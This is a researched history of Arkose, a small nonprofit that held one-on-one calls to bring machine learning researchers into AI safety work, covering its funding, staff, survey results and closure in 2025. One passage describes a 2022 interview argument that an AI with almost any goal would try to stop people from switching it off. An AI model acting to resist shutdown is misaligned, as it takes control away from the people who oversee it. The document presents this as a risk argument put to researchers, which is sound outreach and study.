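# Arkose: the founding, team and history of an AI safety outreach nonprofit, 2023 to 2025

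## Before Arkose: the 2022 interviews and the AI Safety Field Building Hub

Arkose was a small nonprofit that tried to bring experienced machine learning researchers and engineers into AI safety research, mainly through one-on-one video calls. Vael Gates, a cognitive scientist, founded it in 2023, and it closed in June 2025 for lack of money. By Arkose's count, its staff spoke with 311 such researchers and engineers in its last year and a half.

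AI safety is research and other work that aims to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI systems. Much of it is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Field-building means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field, as opposed to doing the research. Gates describes their own career as field-building, which they define as "enabling and growing" the technical and governance communities that work on AI safety.

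Most of the public record of Gates's early projects is on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI with many of the same readers. Authors on both sites write for a largely sympathetic audience, and nearly everything in this part of the history comes from Gates or people who worked with Gates.

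Vael Gates earned a PhD in neuroscience at UC Berkeley in 2021, studying computational models of how people collaborate, then spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford, according to a Stanford FSI biography. At that time, students who wanted to try AI safety research could apply to a fair number of programs that offered a mentor and some money, but Gates thought the field neglected people at PhD level and above. Established researchers are less willing than college students to change careers without a lot of infrastructure around them. In Gates's view, the wider AI research community would first have to accept safety work enough that it brought prestige and jobs.

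Gates also thought that clumsy outreach to researchers could do more damage than clumsy outreach to students. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) warns young effective altruists not to think of researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates, who had just held 97 interviews with researchers, wrote that people with established careers have worked-out views of the world, and that fitting a new idea into those views takes dialogue and some attention to the individual.

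### The 97 interviews

The interviews took place over Zoom in February and March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates wrote to people cold and paid them for their time. Some of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with ties to effective altruism. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $9,900 to Gates in February 2022 for a study of AI researchers' perceptions of safety.

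Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees by emailing researchers chosen at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five by recommendation, according to *Interviews*, a page that Arkose later kept on its site. The 92 were not a fully random sample, because they included only people who agreed to spend an hour talking with a stranger about the future of AI. The group was not especially senior. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students, ten were assistant professors and three were full professors, and the median age, estimated from graduation dates, was 30.

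Gates followed a loose script, which began by asking whether and when there would be an AI system general enough to do any current human job, such as a chief executive's. Gates then presented two arguments. The first, the alignment problem, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Researchers find it hard to express such goals in mathematics that a system can optimize, and this might remain hard. The second argument was that a system with almost any goal has an instrumental incentive to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Gates asked what each interviewee thought of the two arguments and, in many cases, whether they would consider working on alignment.

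Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the conversation that such general systems would come eventually, but only about a third of that group expected them within 50 years. Interviewees were split on both arguments. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people whose answers about doing alignment research were recorded, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. That share, about a quarter, probably overestimates interest among researchers in general, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had already rejected the arguments.

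The interviews predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Gates's example of an advanced system was GPT-3. A researcher who thought in March 2022 that general AI was centuries away may well have thought otherwise a year later, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Arkose's staff would have heard when they began their own calls.

The follow-up had more influence on what Gates did next. On 29 July 2022, about five months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 participants two yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) reports that 42 people (51% of those who replied) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. These are 43% and 12% of all 97 interviewees.

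A 95% reply rate months after a single conversation is good evidence that people did not resent being interviewed. Their answers are weaker evidence because they are self-reports written to the interviewer. The question about beliefs also did not specify the direction of the change, so a researcher who had become more convinced that the risk was overblown could truthfully have answered yes. None of the 12 people who reported a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, which Gates found strange.

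Gates later spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that would predict a useful conversation and found little. Neither interviewees' expectations about when general AI would arrive nor their sympathy for the two arguments predicted whether they would report an effect months later. People who said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something tended to report a lasting effect (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), but an interviewer can only learn this during the conversation. Gates concluded that researchers open to alignment work wanted concrete technical problems close to their existing work, and that general philosophical arguments gave them nothing to start on.

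### The Hub and the collapse of FTX

Gates announced the AI Safety Field Building Hub on 28 July 2022, the day before the follow-up emails went out. The idea came from seeing that people who wanted to do field-building had to make everything up alone, while those who wanted to do safety research could join a program and receive a project and a mentor. The Hub would hire field-builders as remote contractors for an initial two months each, at roughly $60,000 to $80,000 a year. Other organizations could hand over projects they had no time for.

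The project at the top of Gates's list would test whether other people could do what Gates had done, by training them, putting them under a respectable name and having them talk to researchers one-on-one. Gates called this the riskiest project on the list and said it might quickly turn out to be a bad idea. The list also included, lower down, analysis of the interview transcripts, a scheme for sending researchers safety arguments to critique, workshops at the big AI conferences, and help for anyone trying to make a feature film about AI safety.

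The money came mainly from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had opened to the public that February with the stated purpose of improving humanity's long-term prospects, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied most of its money. Gates was still inviting applications on 31 October. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned. They wrote in an open letter, reported by Fortune (2022), that the fund would probably be unable to honor "many committed grants". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Gates stopped hiring on 12 November.

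The fund's grantees faced possible demands to return money as well as missing payments. Some were trying to pay grants back before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. Gates's retrospective mentions "our familiar friend clawbacks" among the things that took up time. Other funding was also becoming harder to get. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new bar.

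The Hub continued its existing projects until the FTX money was nearly used up, and closed at the start of February 2023 after about six months. The retrospective also lists Stanford, the Long-Term Future Fund and two anonymous donors as funders. FTX's collapse was only part of the reason for the closure. It ended any hope of growth, but Gates wrote that field-building had been draining even before then, and that they had already tried many changes to make the work sustainable.

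### What the Hub produced

One of the Hub's two main projects was a reading survey, which Gates ran with the machine learning researcher Collin Burns. They sent about five hours of safety readings and questions to researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or a third large conference, ICLR, and 28 people finished the pilot. Gates published the ratings that December in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). Participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. Their favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both well liked among effective altruists, ranked near the bottom. In comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

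Gates's own talk about the interviews, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), came second. That result should carry somewhat less weight because participants could see the authors' names and Gates was running the survey. One reader calculated that the gap between first and second place on the question about liking could easily be due to chance.

Two other readers raised more fundamental objections. One pointed out that the best-liked pieces were the least direct about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A gentler introduction might therefore recruit people to problems that have little to do with that risk. The other reader thought the exercise assumed the arguments were correct and treated the researchers' disagreement as a matter of framing, when knowledgeable people might have good reasons for their priorities.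 Gates referred this reader to the talk, which goes through the interviewees' reasons for disagreeing. That is a fair reply for the interviews, but the survey was designed to find which materials were persuasive.

The pilot had mixed results as outreach. Of the 28 people willing to finish the five-hour survey, Gates judged from their responses that eight ended up fairly or highly interested in alignment (two of them highly) and two seemed "actively aggravated". Gates, who worried about the harm of bad outreach to senior people, called the ratio "not great" and wanted better numbers before sending the survey to more people.

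The Hub's other main product was a website, AI Risk Discussions, which opened in February 2023 to present the interviews to a technical audience. In May 2022 Gates had published 11 transcripts and expected to keep the other 86 private, since they belonged to an academic study under ethics review. Many of those interviewees then gave permission, and the Hub anonymized and released 72 more, for a total of 83. The announcement, *"AI Risk Discussions" website* (2023), credits Lukas Trötzmüller with an interactive walkthrough of common views and counterarguments, Maheen Shermohammed with the statistical analysis, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with tagging the transcripts by theme, and Michael Keenan with putting the site together. The analysis describes the tagging as a weak point, since one person did most of it, knowing which interviewee each transcript came from, and Gates did not check all of it.

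### What failed, and a plan for something smaller

The Hub's two central promises were to take on field-building projects that other people suggested and to mentor newcomers. In a retrospective, Gates admitted to having "basically failed" at the first. Few of the suggestions appealed more than what Gates already wanted to do, and there was hardly anyone to whom Gates felt happy delegating a large project. As for mentoring, Gates found the cycle of hiring, training and evaluating people stressful, and preferred to work with a few colleagues who already thought in much the same way. The plan to train other interviewers produced a couple of good candidates but went no further.

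Gates did not do an impact assessment either. Gates knew that it should count people who took up alignment research and would not have done so otherwise, but admitted to being "too lazy to do one or figure out how". Gates relied instead on the follow-up emails and impressions from the pilot survey.

If new funding came, Gates wanted a narrower organization that would work only on outreach to machine learning researchers, with a small team and no open call for projects. It would give up the Hub's name so that a more ambitious group could use it, and would "probably" be called Arkose, which Arkose later explained is the name of a rock. In February 2023, Gates had not yet decided to start this organization, and Arkose was only its likely name. Some secondary listings give 2022 as the year of Arkose's founding, but that date fits the Hub.

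Gates described the plan as a "survey + interview(?)" group, with a deliberate question mark, and it was not yet an organization built around calls. Surveys could reach many people with little effort, and Gates enjoyed making them. A better version of the reading survey would come first, perhaps followed by one for China. Interviews offered more personal attention than any other format, but Gates, an introvert, found them tiring. More structured conversations might be easier to sustain, or safety researchers could be paired with other AI researchers and do the talking themselves. Gates had also noticed that neither format would help researchers who had heard the arguments and become interested but had no obvious next step. There was no good list of existing papers to give a specialist in a particular subfield who wanted to start a project.

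Gates planned to apply to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, and probably to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The latter paid for Arkose's start later in 2023. In the meantime, Gates planned to take a break of two to five months to try other kinds of field-building, and was open to joining someone else's organization instead.

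## The founding and first year under Vael Gates, 2023 to mid-2024

The money for Arkose came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In spring 2023, SFF recommended a $683,000 grant for general support (*SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023). Only nine of the announcement's 30 recommendations were larger. The list was public by 30 April, when Austin posted a chart of it (*Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, 2023).

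The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organizes applications and evaluations but leaves the giving to donors. Two donors took part in the first round of 2023: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Six recommenders assessed the applications. For each application, a recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do. An algorithm then distributes simulated money by taking the recommenders in turn and giving the next dollar where that recommender estimates it would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the result and revise their estimates until their last meeting. The donors decide how much to defer to each recommender, and in this round they could also adjust the final amounts.

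SFF designed this procedure to favor applications that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not, so Arkose's grant is weak evidence that the recommenders as a group believed in it. They also had only a plan to judge. Gates had also been talking to Open Philanthropy, which wanted to see a full proposal, but a year later SFF was the only funder Gates named.

The money was to go to Players Philanthropy Fund, Arkose's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers donations for a project without charitable status of its own. WhiteBox Research, another AI safety group with the same sponsor, describes the fund as a Texas nonprofit corporation and tax-exempt public charity. Gates was familiar with the arrangement because the Hub had also worked under a fiscal sponsor.

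### From surveys to calls

Gates posted a talk about AI risk on the EA Forum on 1 April 2023 and did not post there again until 15 February 2024, the date of Arkose's public launch. Arkose later dated its first calls to December 2023. Gates called the period before the announcement a soft launch, in which Arkose had put more effort into emailing researchers than into publicity.

In the launch post, *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Gates (2024) invited professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers to request a call. The post's only comment was Gates's own list of questions and answers, which began with "This is cool! Why haven't I heard of this?"

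The launch post does not mention surveys, although a better version of the reading survey had been at the top of Gates's plans a year earlier. Neither the post nor Arkose's later announcements explain the change. The most likely reason is the pilot's mixed result. According to the *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, that result and the loss of funding had kept Gates from expanding the survey. SFF's grant solved the funding problem, and because it was for general support, Gates could spend it on other work.

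Gates had also been worrying about what an interested researcher should do next. Gates planned to keep thinking about these next steps but wrote that they "wouldn't be focuses of the org". Help with next steps eventually became most of what Arkose offered. Unlike the 2022 interviewees, people who had calls with Arkose got free advice and were supposed to leave with something to do.

### What a call offered

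To qualify for a call, a person needed experience in AI or machine learning and had to be a professor, PhD student, or industry researcher or engineer. Arkose called this group "mid-career", although it included PhD students. Gates wrote that Arkose was most helpful to people who were relatively new to the safety of advanced AI. Arkose turned down everyone else, though Gates thought the criteria might widen later.

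Each call was meant to last 30 to 45 minutes and began with the person's situation and questions. Arkose's staff could then go through grants, jobs, fellowships and sources of computing power, and recommend safety papers in the person's research area and a shortlist of more general readings. They could also introduce the person to possible mentors and collaborators, such as senior researchers, PhD students or people in industry. After the call, Arkose offered six months of support "as needed", helping people weigh new options, following up on their plans and telling them about new resources.

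Arkose later found that only 4% of the people it spoke with had a second or third call, so if people used that support, most of it must have happened by email. Calls averaged 37 minutes over the organization's lifetime.

In a later comment on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, Arkose said its staff spoke differently with researchers who had replied to a cold email than with people who had come looking for advice. Many of the researchers they had emailed knew little about AI safety, so staff first explained why someone might worry about large-scale risks from AI, then discussed safety work close to the researcher's own field. With people who already knew the arguments, staff could go straight to specific next steps, where their knowledge of what safety organizations needed was more useful.

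In the same discussion, Arkose explained that presenting a call as career coaching did not always suit academics. It often worked better to tell them that AI safety was a serious field, with papers at the top conferences and money for research. Staff often told professors about funds that were open for applications. This fits the preference for concrete problems that Gates had noticed in the interviews. It is also a fairly soft pitch, because a professor can take safety funding for a project that overlaps with existing work without changing their mind about the risk. One reader of the 2022 reading survey had already worried about recruiting people this way.

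Arkose's service most resembled the one-on-one advising at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. Gates thought that many people would benefit from talking to both. Unlike 80,000 Hours, Arkose specialized in technical AI safety and in people already some way into a career. Salman Mohammadi, an AI research engineer who had a call with Gates, wrote in a testimonial for Arkose's website that mid- and late-career people may not suit the usual ways into technical safety research.

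Mohammadi's testimonial is one of ten on an archived copy of Arkose's home page. Arkose chose them, so they show what satisfied callers valued, not how a typical call went. Zhen Ning David Liu, a PhD student at Cambridge, thought the most useful part was a "Quickstart guide". Christian Schroeder de Witt, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, credited Gates with introducing him to key people during a visit to the AI safety community in Berkeley. Brad Knox, a research professor of computer science, had noticed that his research plans resembled those of the alignment community and wanted to understand the community and its funding.

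Several of these people were already moving toward AI safety when they spoke to Arkose. Knox had come to the idea himself, and Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, was already planning to change careers. A call could save such people time and prevent false starts, but it probably did not change what they wanted to work on. None of the ten describes going into a call with no interest in safety and coming out convinced.

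### The name and the website

Arkose is a feldspar-rich sandstone. Gates did not mind how people pronounced the name, and set the organization the goal of ranking arkose.org above the rock's Wikipedia page in search results. The organization can be confused with Arkose Labs, an unrelated fraud-prevention company.

At the launch the website had two main lists. One, called Resources, covered grants, computing power, fellowships and jobs. Gates argued that most such lists were for other audiences, while Arkose picked entries that would help professors, PhD students and industry professionals. The other was a still unfinished list of AI safety papers that visitors could filter by topic. It partly provided the list that Gates had found missing in 2023. Gates asked people with machine learning expertise to help review Arkose's materials, either paid or unpaid.

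A later version of the list, Arkose's *AI Safety Papers*, suggests what the staff thought a newcomer should read. It has sections on tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), resistance to adversarial attacks, deceptive behavior, and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot easily judge). Each section has three or four papers and a short explanation of why the topic matters.

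The reading survey seems to have influenced the page. The recommended blog posts include Jacob Steinhardt's, which were the participants' favorite, and an essay by the researcher Sam Bowman on why people who work on language should engage with AI safety. Bowman's essay had come third in the survey, as Gates reported in 2022. The page does not include the Cotra essay or the Carlsmith talk, which ranked near the bottom.

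On the same page, Arkose says a Strategic Advisory Panel of experts helped choose the papers, but it does not name the panel's members. Arkose described their role as reviewing the list periodically. The launch post does not mention a panel, so Arkose may have set it up later.

The 2022 interviews were also added to the site, on its *Interviews* page. They may have been added some time after the founding, because Gates was still directing visitors to the AI Risk Discussions website for the results while running Arkose.

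### Three people and a vacancy

Arkose launched with a staff of three. Zach Thomas and Audra Zook worked in operations, and Gates ran the organization and appears to have held most of the calls, despite finding such conversations tiring. Eight of the ten testimonials mention Gates by name.

Within six weeks of the launch post, Gates advertised on the EA Forum for someone to take over the calls, with applications due by 30 March 2024. Arkose's full job description, *AI Safety Call Specialist*, described a full-time remote contractor who would speak with researchers several times a day, write to them afterwards, arrange introductions and maintain Arkose's network of experts. The pay was $75,000 to $95,000 a year without benefits, or about $56,000 to $71,000 for the nine-month contract.

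Arkose wanted applicants who enjoyed talking to professionals, could hold their own in a disagreement, and could skim a paper's abstract and explain its main idea. They did not need to be machine learning researchers. Ideally, by the time of an interview, they could say in one sentence what scalable oversight is and why it matters. Hiring typically consisted of two interviews and a two-day paid trial, and it included a role-play in which Gates played an AI professional.

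In effect, Gates was returning to the Hub's plan of training other interviewers. The modest technical requirements made it easier to find candidates. They also carried some risk, because participants in the reading survey preferred to hear about safety from other machine learning researchers, and the specialist would be speaking to professors about their own subject.

Applicants also learned that a larger AI safety organization might absorb Arkose, or that Gates might go part-time. Arkose expected the job to stay the same in either case and to continue past the nine months if it raised the money, but it had not yet secured funding for 2025. A specialist who started in April would have finished the contract around the end of 2024.

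It is unclear whether Gates filled the position, since Arkose did not mention a call specialist in its later announcements. In mid-2024 Arkose announced that Victoria Brook would succeed Gates as executive director. By then the organization had held 161 calls in a little over six months, or about six a week. In a comment on the announcement, Gates wrote that it had been hard to find someone as skilled as Brook to lead the outreach to researchers.

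## Victoria Brook's leadership and the results of the calls, mid-2024 to 2025

Arkose announced the change of director on the EA Forum in the summer of 2024, probably in July or early August, because Brook took over the calls in late June and the announcement's total of 161 calls is only eight more than the 153 that Arkose later credited to Gates. Gates stayed on as president, an advisory role, and became head of community at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and runs events for the field. The business directory The Org lists Gates at FAR.AI from April 2024, so that job may have overlapped with directing Arkose for a few months. Gates was later head of content at FAR.AI and has since left.

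Arkose attributed all its calls to either Gates or Brook, so Gates probably never filled the call specialist position advertised that spring. Brook ran the organization and held the calls herself.

Brook had a background in medicine and neuroscience from the University of Edinburgh. She had then worked for several small AI safety groups, including aisafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, and AI Safety Quest, which helps newcomers find their way around the field. She says on her website that she has organized talks by experts from Google DeepMind and Anthropic and taught undergraduate and graduate courses. She had also written research guides, according to *Victoria Brook*, her staff biography at Arkose. Like Gates, she came from a neighboring science and had worked in field-building before she began working with machine learning researchers.

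Maris Sala, the operations lead, had a background in operations and security. Sala had helped set up ARENA, a training program for engineers who want to do technical safety work, and the London extension of SERI MATS, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors.

It is unclear when Zach Thomas and Audra Zook left. Both worked for Arkose in February 2024. Around the end of that year, when Arkose applied for funding on Manifund, it listed only Brook, Sala and an advisor, Gates.

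### More help after the call

Under Brook, people still usually had one call with Arkose, and most of the additions to the program came after that call. Arkose could introduce people to 38 AI safety experts by the time of the Manifund application, and to 41 by June 2025. It matched people with experts by research interests and career stage. An expert could discuss the literature in more technical depth than a first call allowed, or talk through a specific project. This partly made up for the fact that neither Gates nor Brook was a machine learning researcher.

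Arkose asked people about these introductions six weeks later. Of the 14 who replied, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine rated the connection as valuable or extremely valuable. Seven of the nine experts who gave feedback after such a conversation were positive. These results are good but come from very few people, and Arkose did not say how many introductions it had made.

Brook also had people set goals during the call, and Arkose offered to check in with them later. A little over a third of participants (114) set goals for a check-in. Arkose did not report how many of them met their goals, which would have been a more informative figure.

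Arkose added a database of researchers to its website, adapting one that Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher, had stopped maintaining. On the later version of the site, visitors could filter the entries by institution and role and find professors working on safety who were hiring PhD students or postdocs. Arkose also sent a regular newsletter listing grants, jobs and sources of computing power.

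### Staying small

Arkose did not want to grow quickly. It thought the number of experienced machine learning people worth contacting was fairly small, and it wanted to avoid making AI safety look "junior or inexpert" to them. Gates had worried about much the same thing in 2022.

Arkose would consider hiring a second person to hold calls, but only someone it was particularly excited about. It now regarded some technical understanding of the safety literature as key to a good call, and people who had it were in high demand. Gates's advertisement had asked for less technical understanding. With a specialist, Arkose thought it could hold up to 800 calls a year. If it could not find one, it might automate some of Brook's other work and reach about 450.

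Both figures look optimistic compared with Brook's actual pace. Arkose's call count rose by 150 between the handover announcement and the organization's closure, or about three a week, roughly half the pace under Gates. Even the lower target would have required her to hold two to three times as many calls.

Arkose was more willing to try new audiences. It contacted cybersecurity professionals as a trial and wanted to do more of this, but published no results. It also thought some astrophysicists could move into AI safety fairly quickly, because they already use machine learning on very large datasets. It ruled out governance outreach because it thought other organizations, such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, were better placed to do it.

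Arkose had also tried to get more referrals from other AI safety groups, but concluded that much of the impact that would not have happened without it came from emailing people directly. In comments on its later Manifund appeal, Arkose said that about 62% of its calls came from emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. By its own assessment after each call, 46% of those authors had known nothing about AI safety, and a further 25% had heard only vague arguments. The other calls were with people who came through organizations such as 80,000 Hours and MATS (the later name of SERI MATS), or who applied themselves, and they generally knew more. So fewer than half of all calls were with people whom Arkose had emailed itself and who had known little or nothing about AI safety.

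### The survey after each call

After each call, Arkose sent the participant a feedback form asking how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety. It published cumulative results four times. The dates of the second and third sets of results are estimates based on the pace of the calls. The last column is the number of people who reported acceleration divided by the total number Arkose had spoken to.

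| Date | Total | Answered the survey | Of those, reported acceleration | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 161 calls | 86 | 79% (68 people) | 42% |
| About the end of 2024 | 223 calls | 115 | 77% (about 89) | 40% |
| Spring 2025 | nearly 300 calls | 51% or 52% | 79% | about 41% |
| June 2025 | 311 professionals | 52% (about 162) | 78% (about 126) | 41% |

The percentages are very stable, as expected when most of the people in each row were also in the row above. In spring 2025, when Arkose warned that it might have to close, it gave the response rate as 52% in the text and 51% in a footnote, a difference that does not affect the result.

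Most of the reported accelerations were short. In the first set of results, 53 of the 86 respondents expected to get involved up to three months sooner, and 12 expected to do so three to twelve months sooner. Three reported a "significant trajectory change", and the remaining 18 reported no acceleration. By the end of 2024, the most common answer was one to three months, from 42 of 115 people. Three people still reported a significant trajectory change, so apparently none of the about 29 new respondents chose that answer.

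Arkose thought that speeding up a professor by one to three months was "a great outcome". Those 42 answers add up to between three and a half and ten and a half years. That is a lot for 42 calls of about half an hour, if the forecasts were right and the people went on to do safety work.

### How far the answers can be trusted

On 23 June 2025, Arkose announced that it was closing. It wrote in the announcement that it had called 311 professionals and that "78% of those professionals" had said the call accelerated their involvement. According to a footnote, the 78% covers only the 52% who gave feedback. That means about 126 of roughly 162 respondents reported acceleration, and those 126 are about 41% of everyone Arkose had called.

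That 41% is a minimum because it counts all 149 people who did not answer as unaffected. If the call had accelerated every one of them, the share would be 89%. The true share is probably well below 89%, because people who got little from a call have less reason to fill in a form about it. If those who did not answer were half as likely to have benefited as those who did, the overall share would be about 59%. Arkose's published numbers are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

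The answers are also weak evidence. Participants had just received free, friendly help and were reporting to the organization that gave it. They were predicting their own behavior, often before they had done anything. To say that a call had sped up their involvement by two months, they had to guess when they would have become involved without it. That is a sensible question for someone who already plans to change careers, but an odd one for a researcher who first heard of AI safety that afternoon and might otherwise never have worked on it. The headline percentages combine both kinds of people.

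A comparison group would have helped show whether the calls changed what people did. Only a small minority of the people Arkose invited accepted, and they may have been curious enough to look into AI safety anyway. Arkose could have delayed a random half of the calls by a few months and compared what the two groups did in the meantime. This would have been awkward with busy professors, and at three to six calls a week the groups would have taken a long time to fill. Without such a comparison, the survey mainly shows that people who answered it tended to think the call was useful.

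Arkose acknowledged that a few people had found their calls "actively unhelpful", though it thought such cases were rare. It offered to share examples on request.

### Six months later

Arkose also used a short form to ask people what they had done in the six months after their call. It had 12 responses by the time of the Manifund application. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research that they would not otherwise have done.

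These outcomes are better measures than a forecast, and Arkose's purpose was to bring about research that would not otherwise exist. But 12 is a very small number. Gates had held most of the first 161 calls by late June, so the form could probably have gone to a hundred or more people, and those who had changed jobs or started a project had the most to report. The five and the three may also overlap, and people who applied for jobs did not necessarily get them. Arkose noted that many of the jobs and grants it was most excited about were already very competitive.

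Gates's two-question follow-up in 2022 had a far higher response rate, with 82 of 86 people replying. Gates had paid them for the interviews, which must have helped, but an equally short email to participants might have given Arkose much stronger evidence than either of its forms did.

After the closure announcement, a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research among the people it spoke to. Arkose replied that its caution about data privacy made it hard to share specific successes, and posted a graph of the six-month answers. That caution is reasonable towards people who spoke in confidence, but it means outsiders cannot look up a few of the professors and check what they have published since.

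In its Manifund application, Arkose acknowledged that its approach might be too hard. It was asking people to change research direction mid-career, usually after one conversation about a subject many of them hardly knew. It also acknowledged that AI safety might not be short of researchers. In that case, Arkose might concentrate on academics, who can work on safety with little or no help from the existing community.

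### Gates and Brook compared

Arkose tried to check whether its calls had become less effective after its founder left. Of the people who gave feedback after a call with Gates, 79% reported acceleration, compared with 76% of the 38 who gave feedback after a call with Brook, a difference of about one person in Brook's group. The sample is too small to show that the two were equally good, since Brook's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%, but there is no sign of a collapse. Gates had also reviewed a number of Brook's calls and, according to Arkose, was enthusiastic about the organization in its new form.

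Brook may have had the harder job, because Arkose had emailed its most promising contacts first. A lead machine learning researcher at a university spin-out wrote that Brook had helped them weigh their career options and pointed out opportunities they had not come across.

Arkose wrote that it had held 223 calls, but the 153 it attributed to Gates and the 81 to Brook add up to 234. It did not explain the difference. The 223 may be the number of people, with repeat calls included only in the other two figures. At the 4% rate of repeat callers that Arkose later gave, about nine of the 223 people would have had a second call, and a couple of third calls would account for the rest. The discrepancy is too small to affect any of the survey results.

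### Fewer replies to the emails

The clearest decline after the handover was in the response rate to Arkose's cold emails, which fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people a week. At the upper end, weekly responses would have fallen from 14 or 15 to eight or nine.

At Arkose's overall response rate of 2.3%, even 200 emails a week for 18 months would have brought in about 360 responses. Its final count of calls from direct email was 179. Either about half of the people who responded never had a call, or Arkose did not keep up that pace throughout.

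Arkose gave two explanations for the fall. First, it had ranked its contacts in late 2023 and worked down the list, so by the time Brook took over, it was writing to people it was less sure would be interested. Second, Gates had worked on Pacific time and Brook worked on British time, so researchers in the United States, where many of Arkose's contacts lived, had to book their calls in the morning. Arkose was looking for new contacts and adjusting Brook's hours, and thought a second caller based in the US would help considerably.

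Both explanations are plausible. An ageing list should lower the response rate gradually and everywhere, while the time difference should lower it mostly in America and from the week Brook started. Arkose reported only the overall rates, and may not have been able to separate them by country, since it later admitted that it did not track people's locations well. It had location data for 56% of its calls, and 90% of those were with people in the US, the UK or Europe. The other 17 included calls with researchers in China, Korea and Singapore.

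A third possibility is that it mattered whose name was on the invitation. Arkose barely personalized its first email beyond distinguishing academia from industry, so recipients had little to judge it by except the sender and the organization, and Gates could mention a postdoctoral position at Stanford.

The share of calls that came from direct email also fell. Arkose put it at 66% around the end of 2024 and 62% the following spring, and its final count of 179 is about 58% of the 311 calls. Part of the decline may reflect a change of definition, because the later figures cover only authors at the three big conferences. If the decline was real, Arkose was speaking to relatively more people who already knew about AI safety, and by its own reasoning those calls made the least difference.

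## The search for money and the closure, late 2024 to June 2025

By the end of 2024, SFF's 2023 grant had paid for nearly all of Arkose's expenses, and Arkose expected it to run out in May or June 2025. Arkose asked for more money on Manifund. The request is undated, but its call totals suggest that Arkose wrote it between late November 2024 and early January 2025.

Running Arkose at its existing size cost around $25,000 a month. On Manifund, Arkose asked for at least $75,000, enough for three months, which it thought was the least time it would need to find further funding. With $300,000 it could keep going for a year, and it did not think it could use more than $383,100 in that time without losing focus. The only other recent income it listed was a $10,000 "speculation grant" from SFF, which would have covered about 12 days. Arkose did not say in its later announcements whether the Manifund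 request had raised anything.

### The cost of a call

Arkose told donors that a call would cost about $1,000, which is $300,000 divided by the 300 calls it expected to hold in a year. That price included the website and everything else Arkose did. But Brook spoke to about 160 people between late June 2024 and June 2025, which at $25,000 a month comes to about $1,900 each.

Over Arkose's whole life, the average was higher still, at about $2,200 for each of the 311 people it spoke to, if it spent all $693,000 of the two grants it disclosed. Start-up costs explain part of the difference. The SFF money arrived in mid-2023 and the first calls took place that December, so Arkose spent five or six months setting up the organization, building the website and ranking its contacts. At its later monthly rate of spending, that would have cost $125,000 to $150,000. Without that cost, the average falls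 to about $1,800, close to the cost under Brook. The grants also paid for lists of papers and grants that anyone could use without booking a call. But most of the gap between $1,000 and $2,200 arose because Arkose held fewer calls than it forecast.

For a funder, the cost per result mattered more. About 126 people reported that a call had accelerated their involvement, usually by an expected one to three months, at a cost of around $5,500 per report. An industry researcher earns more than that in the same period, so Arkose would have looked like a bargain to a funder who believed the forecasts. A funder who thought only one in five would come true would have estimated the cost at $27,500 for each person who actually started earlier.

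### How Arkose thought it might fail

In the same request, Arkose described three ways the project could fail. One was having too few people to contact. To find more, it was considering a stall or event at machine learning conferences, rewards for referrals, and advertising through computer science departments at top universities. It also expected the supply of suitable researchers to grow every year.

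Arkose was emailing 200 to 500 people a week. Even if everyone who responded had a call, the response rate under Brook meant that Arkose had to email about 225 people a week to reach 300 calls a year, and about 600 a week to reach the 800 it thought possible with a second caller.

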